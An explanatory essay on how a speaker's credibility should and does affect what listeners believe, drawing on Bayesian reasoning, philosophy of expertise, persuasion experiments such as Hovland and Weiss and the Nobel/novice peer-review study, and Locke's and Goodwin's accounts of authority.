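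If listeners trust a speaker less after a surprising claim, those with mistaken beliefs will tend to distrust people who say true things, and will then discount whatever else those people say. Collins and colleagues point out that two groups who start with opposite views could drift further apart in this way, even though everyone in both groups is following a reasonable rule.

### Counting credibility twice

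In the table above, the trainee reached 31 per cent after one speaker made the surprising claim. That figure already allows for the possibility that the speaker is unreliable. But he might decide it was too generous, because his trust in the speaker has fallen to 23 per cent, and recalculate from the beginning using that lower trust. He would then arrive at 15 per cent, having counted the claim's strangeness against it twice, once at the start and again through his reduced trust in the speaker.

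The opposite mistake is to give a trusted speaker too much weight by counting her credibility twice. When a speaker who is 90 per cent likely to be reliable reports conclusive evidence, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the trainee should reach 95 per cent. If he then treats her reliability as a second reason, also with a ratio of 19, he reaches 99.7 per cent without learning anything new. Hahn and colleagues show that source and content together make up a single likelihood ratio, so a listener who has calculated that ratio has already counted the speaker's credibility.

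The trainee can easily make this mistake without doing any arithmetic. He may judge an argument strong partly because the chief gave it, and then add her reputation to his assessment of the argument. Collins and colleagues distinguish between endorsing a conclusion, where the speaker's opinion is the evidence, and passing on evidence such as a test result, where her reliability affects whether it was reported accurately. The chief often does both in one sentence. If her opinion rests entirely on the trial she describes, it adds no evidence beyond the trial, and he should count the two only once.

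### When the listener cannot follow the argument

The trainee has at least understood what the speaker was telling him, but a patient on the ward may understand almost none of it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that such dependence on others is normal even among scientists. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone. He thought a layperson can gain knowledge by relying on an expert, and that doing so is sometimes more rational than thinking the matter through unaided. But he called this reliance blind, since the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons and couldn't assess them.

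Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, accepts the dependence but doubts that it has to be blind. In his example, a stranger in the street utters a sophisticated mathematical statement that you understand but have no idea whether to believe. You have more reason to believe it if you recognise the stranger as a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old child, because you know something about who is likely to get the mathematics right.

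Some philosophers hold that a listener may believe any intelligible statement unless there is a stronger reason not to. As Goldman points out, that principle can't help when two experts contradict each other, because the listener can't believe both. Suppose two specialists disagree in front of a patient about whether the second drug is safe for failing kidneys. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the patient could use:

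- the arguments that each expert gives, including their replies to each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including any degrees or licences they have awarded
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's past record of being right.

The patient can use the arguments without understanding them fully. If one specialist answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is weak evidence that the first knows more, because a quick and confident debater may be wrong.

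A listener can also give too much weight to the number of people who agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio for each follower's agreement is 1, and a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Agreement among ten nephrologists who each examined the trials is much stronger evidence than agreement among ten who read one another's summaries. A colleague's agreement doesn't have to be completely independent to count, as long as that colleague would have been less likely to agree if the first expert had been wrong.

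Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence available to a layperson. A layperson can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse on a certain day, but anyone can see whether it happens. An expert whose predictions keep coming true has earned some trust on questions the layperson can't check. On the ward, however, patients recover or die for many reasons, and a patient rarely sees enough cases to judge whether a specialist is good or just lucky.

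To use these tests well, the patient also has to know which degrees matter, whether a source of funding is worrying, and whether two doctors reached their opinions independently. A patient who does not know these things may apply every test sincerely and still choose the wrong specialist. Goldman's list makes patients' trust less blind, but for many it will remain partly blind, and Hardwig himself sometimes claimed only that trust is partly blind.

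### Should an expert's belief replace the listener's own reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that once a listener has found someone who clearly knows better, that person's belief should replace the listener's other reasons on the question rather than being added to them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

An invented example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a chief and a trainee each choose between two drugs for every patient. The chief picks the better one 90 per cent of the time and the trainee 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 patients in every hundred, and the chief will be right in 36 of those cases. The trainee will be right for 90 patients in a hundred if he always follows the chief, but for only 75 if he follows his own view in a random half of the disagreements.

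But the trainee can follow the chief and still keep his own reasons. Their choice is 93 per cent likely to be right when they agree, and hers is 86 per cent likely to be right when they disagree. If he weighs both opinions correctly, he will choose the same drug as someone who defers, and he will also know which patients to watch more carefully. He would be 90 per cent confident every time if he had replaced his own reasons with her belief.

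Zagzebski's view works better when the chief has already considered the trainee's reasons. If he prefers the first drug because of a laboratory result that she has also weighed, adding his preference to her judgement would count that result twice. Letting his preference replace the result in her reasoning avoids this.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a listener who sets aside all other reasons has no grounds for resisting an authority who says something outrageous. Suppose the chief tells the trainee to give a thousand times the usual dose. The trainee's knowledge of normal doses should stop him, but Zagzebski's rule seems to require him to set it aside. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions the listener weighs with all the other evidence. She also worries about experts who exploit the people who trust them, since their victims are the listeners who most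 need reasons of their own.

A defender of Zagzebski can answer that the rule applies only while the chief is an authority on the question, and that the absurd dose shows something has gone wrong. The chief may have misspoken or be ill. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes much of Lackey's point, because the trainee can recognise the dose as absurd only by consulting his own beliefs about doses. Similarly, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a claim lowers trust only if it conflicts with a prior opinion the listener has kept.

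The weighing view therefore seems better as a general account, although it often recommends deferring almost completely. A trainee who knows that he is right six times in ten should hardly ever overrule someone who is right nine times in ten. He should do so when they disagree so sharply that the other person is more likely to have misspoken than to have said something surprising and true.

### Are arguments from expert opinion weak?

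All this assumes that experts are usually right. In 2013 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued that arguments from expert opinion are weak. Botting (2018) sets out his reasoning in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*. Mizrahi holds that such an argument is weak unless an expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of expertise show experts do little better than chance.

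An answer from an expert who gets yes-or-no questions right 55 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, while an answer from one who is right 90 per cent of the time has a ratio of 9. Mizrahi's conclusion would follow if most experts were like the first. Critics often object that he relies on researchers who are experts on expertise, so if expert opinion were as weak as he says, there would be less reason to accept his evidence. Markus Seidel and Martin Hinton also objected that his evidence concerned predictions made under uncertainty, where nobody should expect great accuracy.

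Botting thinks these critics missed the main fault. An expert who says that a patient will probably recover is expressing less than full belief. Her opinion may be an excellent reason to think recovery probable, but it is a poor reason to be certain of it. Botting says a listener should not take more confidence from an expert's opinion than the expert expressed. By this standard, he argues, most of Mizrahi's examples are strong arguments for modest conclusions. His reply works for cautious experts, but not for those who sound certain and are often wrong.

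Part of the dispute is about what counts as an argument from expert opinion. Mizrahi uses the term for accepting a claim just because an expert said it. If the expert has evidence, he says, we can appeal to the evidence and "cut the middleman". Douglas Walton, who studied everyday forms of argument, thought such an argument also depends on other premises, such as that the expert is trustworthy and has evidence for the claim. Someone who believes a kidney specialist because her past diagnoses have proved correct is relying on both her word and her record. Mizrahi can decline to call that an argument from expert opinion, but it is still a good reason to believe her.

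His challenge is still useful because it prompts the listener to ask about the expert's track record. Some experts learn quickly whether they were right, while others may never find out. An anaesthetist who misjudges a dose knows within minutes, but someone who forecasts an economy twenty years ahead may have retired before the outcome is known. The trainee cannot tell from either job title alone whether the ratio is closer to 1.2 or to 9.

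### When feeling convinced is weak evidence

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a different response to arguments he can't assess. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had once been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, but then so did the rebuttals, and the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds.

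Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Many were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and, since he didn't want to spend thirty years studying it, should accept what professors of archaeology said. He now refuses to change his mind about such subjects even when he can't find a flaw in the argument.

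Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for this. How much being convinced should change his estimate depends on how often an argument of this kind would convince him if its conclusion were true, compared with how often it would if the conclusion were false. Suppose he thinks a theory is 2 per cent likely, and skilled writers could convince him of a true theory 95 per cent of the time and of a false one 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so being convinced should raise his estimate only to 2.1 per cent. If false theories convinced him just 5 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 19 and his estimate should rise to 28 per cent, even though he might feel equally convinced in both cases.

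Other people can use his reading of rival cranks as a test, even if they know no ancient history. If five incompatible theories all seem proven to a reader, at least four of the proofs are bad, and the reader has learned how easily bad proofs on that subject convince them. This resembles Goldman's advice to look at an expert's record, except that readers look at their own.

Alexander says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and gives up on it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He recommends much more caution to other people. He writes that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 per cent of people 99 per cent of the time, though he offers no data for that figure. He also admits a drawback, since only people who remain open to strange arguments can discover that something everybody believes is false.

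A law student's comment on the essay complicates the advice. The student had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the United States Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only one justice, Pierce Butler, dissented. He gave no reasons, and the student couldn't tell whether he was right because of his Catholicism, his contrary temperament or luck. A citizen of the time who distrusted clever arguments would have been right to resist these ones, but one who followed Alexander's other rule, and accepted what the most respected people in the field believed, would have supported the law.

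## How much does the speaker's identity change what people believe?

The trainee can't go back and hear the chief's argument for the first time from the pharmacist, but an experimenter can make a similar comparison using a large group of trainees. Everyone reads the same argument about the two drugs, but a randomly assigned half see the chief's name on it and the rest see the pharmacist's. If those who saw the chief's name end up more convinced, by more than luck would explain, the name must have made the difference.

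A better experiment would include some unsigned copies, because without them nobody could tell whether the chief's name had made the argument more persuasive or the pharmacist's had made it less so. It would also give some readers a strong argument and others a weak one, to test whether people still notice the quality of the reasons when they see an impressive name.

### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

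In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss described an early experiment of this kind. Students in a Yale history class read a booklet of four articles on current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. The submarine article ended with the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the class considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 per cent did. Each article had a version for each side of the dispute, so neither name was always paired with the same conclusion.

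The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated national survey. After subtracting those who moved away from the article's conclusion, 23 per cent moved towards it when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6 per cent when the source was distrusted. The gap varied widely between topics. On submarines, the figures were 36 per cent and zero, but on the future of cinemas the net shift was slightly larger when the article came from a gossip columnist than when it came from *Fortune* magazine. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the results for single topics are rough.

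The students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, answering 84 per cent of quiz questions correctly after articles from sources they trusted and 82 per cent after the others. But the source's name affected how strong the same reasons seemed to them, as when the trainee interprets the chief's words charitably. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72 per cent thought the facts justified its conclusion if they trusted the source, and 51 per cent if they didn't. Among students who didn't already agree, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent.

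Every article in the booklets was signed. Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that their results therefore couldn't show whether trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names had made them less persuasive.

### What remains after a few weeks

When the students answered the same questions four weeks later, the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, so the net change since before the reading was about 12 per cent for the trusted sources and 14 per cent for the distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. The term comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that their opinions had shifted more nine weeks after watching an army film than five days after.

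More than half of the Yale students could still name an article's source when asked, which counts against the obvious explanation that people forget who made the argument. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students remembered the source but no longer thought of it when the topic came up.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect, and some recommended giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data. They measured changes in *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Agreement with credible speakers fell over time by about 0.2. Agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08, but so did the opinions of people who had read no message. On average, then, the discredited messages gained nothing from the delay, although their effect lasted better than that of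 messages from credible speakers.

Persuasion did increase over time, by about 0.25, when people had the ability or motivation to think about the argument and learned only afterwards that they should distrust it. They had probably absorbed the reasons before they had cause to dismiss them. If the trainee reads a persuasive leaflet about the second drug and then notices the manufacturer's logo on the back, he may discount the leaflet that evening but half believe it a month later.

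The combined data also included messages with no named source. Readers found these as persuasive as the same messages from credible speakers, which suggests that in these experiments naming the speaker mainly made distrusted speakers less persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín supposed that readers assume an unnamed author is credible unless told otherwise.

A speaker's credibility can also have a delayed effect. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2016) reported in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* that weak arguments from credible speakers can become more persuasive over time.

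### How a name can replace scrutiny, prompt it or bias it

In the 1980s, psychologists developed two theories of when people attend to reasons and when they attend to the speaker. One is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking about an argument and relating it to what one already knows.

According to this model, how carefully a listener thinks through an argument depends on motivation and ability. The trainee is motivated if the patient is his own, and able if he knows some pharmacology and nobody is paging him. When he has both, he works through the reasons, and his opinion depends on whether his thoughts about them are mostly favourable. When he lacks either, he relies on something easier to judge, such as the chief's expertise. The model predicts that opinions based on reasons last longer. Most listening falls between these two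 extremes, where the speaker's identity can influence how hard the listener thinks.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model draws a similar distinction, between examining the content and applying a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". It adds that a listener wants a certain level of confidence and makes only as much effort as it takes to reach it. Suppose the trainee wants to be 80 per cent sure before changing a mild painkiller. If the chief's word alone makes him 85 per cent sure, he looks no further. If the wrong drug could stop the patient's heart, he might want to be 97 per cent sure, and he would read the trials. The model also allows a listener to examine the content and apply the rule at the same time, so that his trust in the speaker affects how he judges the reasons.

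Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman published the classic test of how much the source of an argument matters in 1981. University students heard a proposal to require final-year students to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject. Some were told it might start the following year, when they would have to take it, and others that it might start in ten years. They heard either strong or weak arguments, attributed to either a high-school class or a national commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor. The quality of the arguments mattered most to the students who might face the examination, while the source mattered more to the others, who had little reason to think hard about the proposal.

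In that experiment, students who had nothing at stake relied on the speaker's name instead of examining the argument. A name can also make people examine an argument more closely, as Joseph Priester and Petty reported in 1995 for people who had reason to doubt the speaker's honesty. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, show why an experimenter needs to vary the argument to tell these two effects apart.

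| Argument and speaker | Name replaces scrutiny | Doubtful name prompts scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument, trusted speaker | 7 | 6 |
| Weak argument, trusted speaker | 7 | 5 |
| Strong argument, doubted speaker | 4 | 8 |
| Weak argument, doubted speaker | 4 | 3 |

The speaker's name determined whether people noticed the quality of the argument. The average ratings in the right-hand column don't show this effect, because they are 5.5 for both speakers.

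Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran showed in 1994 how a source's name can bias people's judgment even when they think carefully. Their participants read about a new telephone answering machine in a text attributed to either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a shop's sales leaflet. The text was clearly favourable, clearly unfavourable or mixed. Participants who thought their opinion unimportant judged the machine by the source, while those who thought it important judged it by the text when the text was clear. When the text was mixed, the second group still thought hard about it, but they viewed the same features more favourably if they believed that *Consumer Reports* had described them.

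This result complicates the usual advice to think carefully. Careful thought protected participants from the name's influence when the evidence was clear, but when it was ambiguous, the name influenced their reasoning. Many long-running arguments persist because the evidence is ambiguous.

### Jurors and difficult testimony

Courts often ask people with no scientific training to assess scientific arguments. In 1996 Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a video of a civil trial in which a man claimed that chemicals at work had made him ill. An expert witness with either outstanding or more modest credentials supported him, explaining the science in either plain or highly technical language. Jurors found the witness with better credentials more persuasive, but only when the testimony was technical.

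The elaboration likelihood model predicts that jurors who can't follow an argument will rely on the witness's credentials, since they can't judge the argument itself. This may also be sensible for a juror who doesn't understand the toxicology, as it was for the patient listening to two kidney specialists. But technical language then favours whichever side has hired the more eminent witness, whether or not that witness's reasoning is better.

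*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of data from 4,502 people. High-credibility speakers were more persuasive than low-credibility ones, with an average difference (*d*) of 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical method. This means the average person who heard a credible speaker was more persuaded than about 65 per cent of those who heard a less credible one. In delayed tests, about two weeks later on average, the difference had shrunk to between 0.21 and 0.23.

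The effect was much larger for some people than for others.

| Listeners | Effect immediately (*d*) | Effect after a delay (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The speaker's credibility mattered most to people who had no opinion on the subject and knew little about it. In this group, the effect had halved by the later test, as both models predict for opinions based on who the speaker is. But among people who already had an opinion, the influence of knowledge was small enough to be due to chance. They seem to have used their existing opinion as a shortcut, just as the others used the speaker's credibility.

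These averages probably exaggerate how much a speaker's identity matters in ordinary life. Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments in which participants clearly recognised one speaker as credible and the other as not. The chief and the pharmacist differ much less in credibility than Oppenheimer and *Pravda* did for Yale students in 1951.

### What makes an argument "strong" in these experiments?

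In much of this research, an argument counts as strong because an earlier group of people found it convincing. Researchers write many arguments, ask a pretest group to think carefully about them, and record their thoughts. Arguments that produce mostly favourable thoughts form the strong set, and those that produce mostly unfavourable ones form the weak set. The researchers have therefore sorted the arguments by persuasive force rather than evidential strength.

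This makes one of the main findings partly circular. The experiments show that people who think carefully are more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, but strong arguments were defined as those that persuade people who think carefully. The experiments don't show that careful thinkers come closer to the truth, because a fallacy that fooled the pretest group would have been classed as a strong argument. Charles Areni and Richard Lutz made a related criticism in 1988, arguing that many of the strong arguments promised better consequences than the weak ones but did not necessarily give better reasons to expect them.

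Petty and Cacioppo answered that they used the two sets to detect whether people were paying attention to the content, and left open what makes an argument good. Someone who reacts the same way to both sets has evidently not engaged with either. This works even if the "strong" arguments are bad, so the experiments are still good evidence about when people rely on the speaker's name instead of scrutinizing the argument. But they are poor evidence that scrutiny improves beliefs. To show that, researchers have to define strength independently of what persuades people, as Hahn and colleagues did when they compared fifty experiments on a drug with a single experiment.

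Replication has also been a problem. The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that people who enjoy thinking distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a large collaboration between laboratories, tested this and didn't find the effect. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu replied the following year that the procedure had departed from good practice, for example in its messages, and they found the effect with a revised procedure. The dispute was about differences between people, not the effect of names, but both predictions rely on the same theory of when people think about content.

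### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Most of these studies used students with no special knowledge of the topic. Specialists evaluating a text in their own field should depend less on the author's name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a real manuscript at a real journal.

The manuscript was a finance paper by two economists at the same institute. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize for economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. Both also helped run the experiment. They had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't identify them by searching for the title. The journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it.

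For the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers who accepted then received the manuscript with Smith's name, with Inoua's name or with no name. No reviewer saw both names. Before opening it they learned that their review would form part of a study, but not what the study was comparing. They recommended the following:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
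|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Compared with leaving the paper unsigned, Smith's name helped it and Inoua's hurt it. In the combined sleeper-effect data, however, a credible name was no more persuasive than no name. A likely reason for the difference is that readers already assume an unsigned article has a competent author, but reviewers don't assume an unsigned manuscript is by a Nobel laureate.

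Reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, including whether the data supported the conclusions, whether the information was new, and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Ratings on all six were higher when the paper carried Smith's name than when it carried no name. With Inoua's name, ratings were lower than with no name on all six, but only three of those differences were statistically significant.

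Huber and colleagues doubt that many reviewers were Smith's friends. The reviewers also couldn't have been trying to please him, because the authors never learned who reviewed the paper. Huber and colleagues attribute the results to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person improves judgements of other things. More experienced reviewers showed the same effect as less experienced ones.

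The names also affected who was willing to review. For two further groups, the invitation named the author. Among researchers who replied, 39 per cent accepted when it named Smith and 29 per cent when it named Inoua, compared with 31 per cent when it named nobody. Those who knew the paper was by Inoua when they agreed to review it judged it more leniently than those who learned his name later. Among these reviewers, the paper did not do significantly worse under his name than unsigned, but it still did better under Smith's name than unsigned. Because invitations commonly name the author, the figure of 65 per cent may overstate a junior author's disadvantage.

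The experiment used one paper, in one field, with one pair of names. The names Smith and Inoua also differ in more than fame. Readers might guess different national origins from them, for example, which could explain part of the gap. The results are strong evidence that a name can greatly affect expert reviewers, but they give little indication of how large the effect is for a typical paper.

### Party leaders and opposing arguments

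Tappin, Berinsky and Rand reached a more encouraging result in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, covering 24 policy issues, on American partisans. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position.

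Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that learning their leader's position changed people's views, often by more than an argument did. But it did not reduce the argument's effect, and this held across different issues and groups of people. Suppose support for a policy stands at 50 on a 100-point scale. An argument in its favour raises support by 5 points, and news that the leader opposes it lowers support by 8. People who received both would end up at about 47 if they gave both their full weight, rather than the 42 or so expected if they stopped listening to the argument once they knew their leader's view.

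Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reproduced the main results, which also held up under several additional checks. This makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely. It doesn't show that the results would hold outside a survey, where partisans usually hear their leader's position together with reasons for it, repeated by sympathetic commentators. The original researchers acknowledged this limit and said that other messages might have produced different results.

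### Readers dislike bare appeals to authority

People may also resist authority when somebody openly offers it as a reason. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans to rate short arguments about topics such as abortion and gun control. Good arguments gave relevant evidence. Inconsistent arguments gave evidence for the conclusion, then against it, then more for it, without explaining how the evidence fitted together. Appeals to authority relied mainly on a public figure's endorsement, such as an argument that abortion should remain legal because President Biden supported abortion rights.

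On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points above appeals to authority. They also rated arguments higher when they already believed the conclusion. Ratings from people at opposite ends of the belief scale differed by about 1.95 points, more than the 1.45 points between good arguments and appeals to authority.

The public figures were politicians, celebrities and organisations, and a politician's endorsement is poor evidence on most of these questions. Participants might have rated a toxicologist's opinion on a poison much higher. The authority-based arguments also contained less evidence of other kinds, which may partly explain their low ratings. Deans-Browne and colleagues measured how good people thought the arguments were, not how far the arguments changed their minds.

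### Why the results differ

The name in the finance paper experiment belonged to the argument's author, whereas the party leaders in the other experiment hadn't written the argument they disagreed with and said nothing about its premises. A reviewer who sees Smith's name may read every ambiguous step as the work of an expert. A Republican who learns that Trump opposes a policy has a new reason to oppose it, but no particular reason to reinterpret a statistic in a message that Trump didn't write. Cohen found that a party's position did change how people interpreted a welfare proposal, but in that experiment the parties backed or opposed the text people were judging.

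The finance paper also left more open to interpretation than the survey messages, which argued for one side of a familiar issue. A finance paper contains many choices that a reviewer can't fully check, and journals have no exact rule for how original a paper must be. Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment suggests that a name biases careful readers most when a text is ambiguous. The reviewers' expertise would have helped them understand the paper, but it wouldn't have removed this ambiguity.

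The dislike of appeals to authority is compatible with both results, because people who reject authority as a reason may still be influenced by it when they assess other reasons. A participant who reads "the President agrees, therefore it is true" can see that the argument rests only on the speaker, and rates it lower. When a reviewer sees Smith's name on a title page, the name isn't presented as a premise, so the reviewer can sincerely report that the data support the conclusions even if the name influenced that judgment.

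These explanations fit the studies, but no experiment has tested them together. Researchers could do so by showing reviewers the same clear or ambiguous paper and naming an eminent economist as either its author or someone who disagrees with it.

### When is a name effect a mistake?

According to the Bayesian account of content and source, two groups who read the same words attributed to different people can come to believe different things without making any error, so the difference is not necessarily bias.

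In an invented example, half of all the papers a journal receives deserve publication, but 80 per cent of those by Nobel laureates do, and 30 per cent of those by unknown authors. A reviewer reads a paper and is mildly disappointed. This reaction is twice as likely if the paper does not deserve publication as if it does, a likelihood ratio of 1/2. If the paper is unsigned, the probability that it deserves publication falls from 50 to 33 per cent. It falls from 80 to 67 per cent if the paper carries a laureate's name, and from 30 to 18 per cent if it carries an unknown author's. A reviewer who rejects anything below 50 per cent will therefore pass the paper only if it carries the laureate's name, without making any mistake in reasoning.

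If reading the paper had given reviewers decisive evidence, the name would hardly have mattered. With a likelihood ratio of 1/20, even the laureate's paper would fall to 17 per cent. So a large name effect shows either that reviewers give the name too much weight or that they learn little from reading the paper. To find out which, we would need to know how often laureates' papers are better and how accurately reviewers judge papers. Huber and colleagues measured neither, and nobody knows whether the paper deserved to pass, so their experiment can't show which of the three groups of reviewers was closest to the truth.

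Some details do suggest error. Smith's reputation may be evidence that he handled data honestly in ways a reviewer can't see. It is hardly evidence about the figures and tables, which reviewers can see for themselves, yet they rated those more highly too. The later convergence at Yale is also hard to defend. The students had learned nothing new about *Pravda*, and Hovland and Weiss found no significant change in how much they trusted the sources after reading the articles. If the students were right to discount the article when they read it, they had no reason to stop a month later.

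An accurate reviewer can still mislead an editor who doesn't realise that the review already takes the author's record into account. Suppose the reviewer of the laureate's paper reports a 67 per cent chance that it deserves publication. If the editor treats this as a judgement of the text alone and then adjusts for the author's record, the odds rise from 2:1 to 8:1, and the editor ends up 89 per cent confident, having counted the Nobel prize twice. The same mistake lowers the figure for the unknown author's paper from 18 per cent to 8. If the reviewer had judged an unsigned copy and reported 33 per cent, the editor could have added the author's record once and reached the correct figure in both cases. Even an editor who thinks the author's record is good evidence therefore has a reason to hide the name from reviewers.

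## What changes when the speaker has power over the listener?

The reviewers of Vernon Smith's paper had nothing to gain or lose by agreeing with him, because he never learned who they were. The trainee on the ward has no such protection, because the chief hears his answer and later writes his evaluation. His agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that her argument is good.

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), listed four ways people try to win others' assent, or at least awe them into silence. One is to cite people whose learning, eminence or power has given them a reputation. Contradicting them seems immodest, and whoever cites them is ready to accuse a resisting listener of impudence. Locke named this the *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the appeal to modesty or shame. He objected that a listener's silence out of respect doesn't show that the other person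 is right.

Locke made a similar objection to speakers who demand that the listener either accept their proof or produce a better one. When a chief says "unless you have a better idea", the trainee may have none, but the chief's plan may still be bad. Locke thought modesty might make someone readier to receive the truth, but that the truth itself had to come from "proofs and arguments".

Modern textbooks often use Locke's Latin name for mistaken appeals to experts. His list of authorities included learned people, whose opinions can be good evidence, but his point about silence still holds. If the trainee would have kept quiet whether or not he agreed with the chief, his silence adds no support to her opinion.

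### Disobedient, imprudent or impudent

Jean Goodwin (1997), in *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam*, used Locke's passage to distinguish the authorities of command, expertise and dignity by asking what people call someone who fails to follow each. A soldier who ignores an order is disobedient and can expect punishment. A patient who ignores medical advice is imprudent and can expect the illness to get worse by itself. Someone who contradicts a person of great dignity is shameless, or impudent, and can expect public embarrassment. Goodwin thinks Locke was describing the authority of dignity.

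The wording of a statement doesn't reliably show which kind of authority the speaker is using. A car mechanic who says "twist this" is giving expert advice in the form of an order. When the Pope defines a doctrine, he states a fact with the authority of command. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, wrote that he would believe the white he saw was black if the Church defined it so. People can't just decide to believe something, but Goodwin notes that they can put themselves in situations where they are likely to come to believe it. A trainee who would find it convenient to agree with the chief can do this by never looking up the trials.

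The chief has all three kinds of authority. If she orders the new drug and the trainee leaves the old one on the chart, he is disobedient. If he dismisses her warning about the patient's kidneys, he is imprudent. If he tells her in front of the whole team that she has misread the trials, some of his colleagues will think him impudent even if he is right.

The old drug will build up in the patient only if the chief is right about the kidneys, but the trainee may face a poor evaluation and an awkward silence whether or not she is right. He can therefore learn something by asking himself whether he is worried about the patient or about the chief's reaction.

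Speakers and listeners can also misunderstand which kind of authority is involved. Goodwin describes a client who discusses a problem with a lawyer or doctor, seems to reach a decision, and then does something entirely different. The professional offered expertise for the client to weigh, but the client responded to the professional's dignity and was too embarrassed to object. In the same way, the chief may sincerely want the trainee's opinion and still not get it.

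Goodwin's main historical example is the Roman Senate in Cicero's time. The Senate couldn't pass laws and had no executive power, yet its advice made it the most powerful body in the state. Senators spoke roughly in order of the highest office they had held. The lowest-ranking senators usually kept silent and, after their seniors had spoken, walked over to the side they supported. Some modern procedures reverse this order so that juniors speak first.

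### Three reasons for the same nod

The psychologist Herbert Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three processes by which people accept influence. In compliance, the listener accepts influence to gain reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, he does so to maintain a relationship that is part of how he sees himself, as when a trainee hopes to become a doctor like the chief. In internalisation, he accepts the view because it fits his values and his understanding of how to achieve them.

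On the ward round, the trainee nods in all three cases. The differences appear later, when they decide whether to prescribe the second drug to similar patients.

| Why he agreed | The chief will see the chart | She won't see it, but he has her in mind | He works elsewhere and isn't thinking of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Prescribes it | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| Identification | Prescribes it | Prescribes it | Doesn't |
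| Internalisation | Prescribes it | Prescribes it | Prescribes it |

Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes his experiment in which Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as controlling things the listeners needed, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker merely brought to mind, and one with neither. As Kelman had predicted, agreement with the powerful speaker appeared only under surveillance, and agreement with the attractive one only when the students had him in mind. Agreement with the credible speaker did not depend on either condition.

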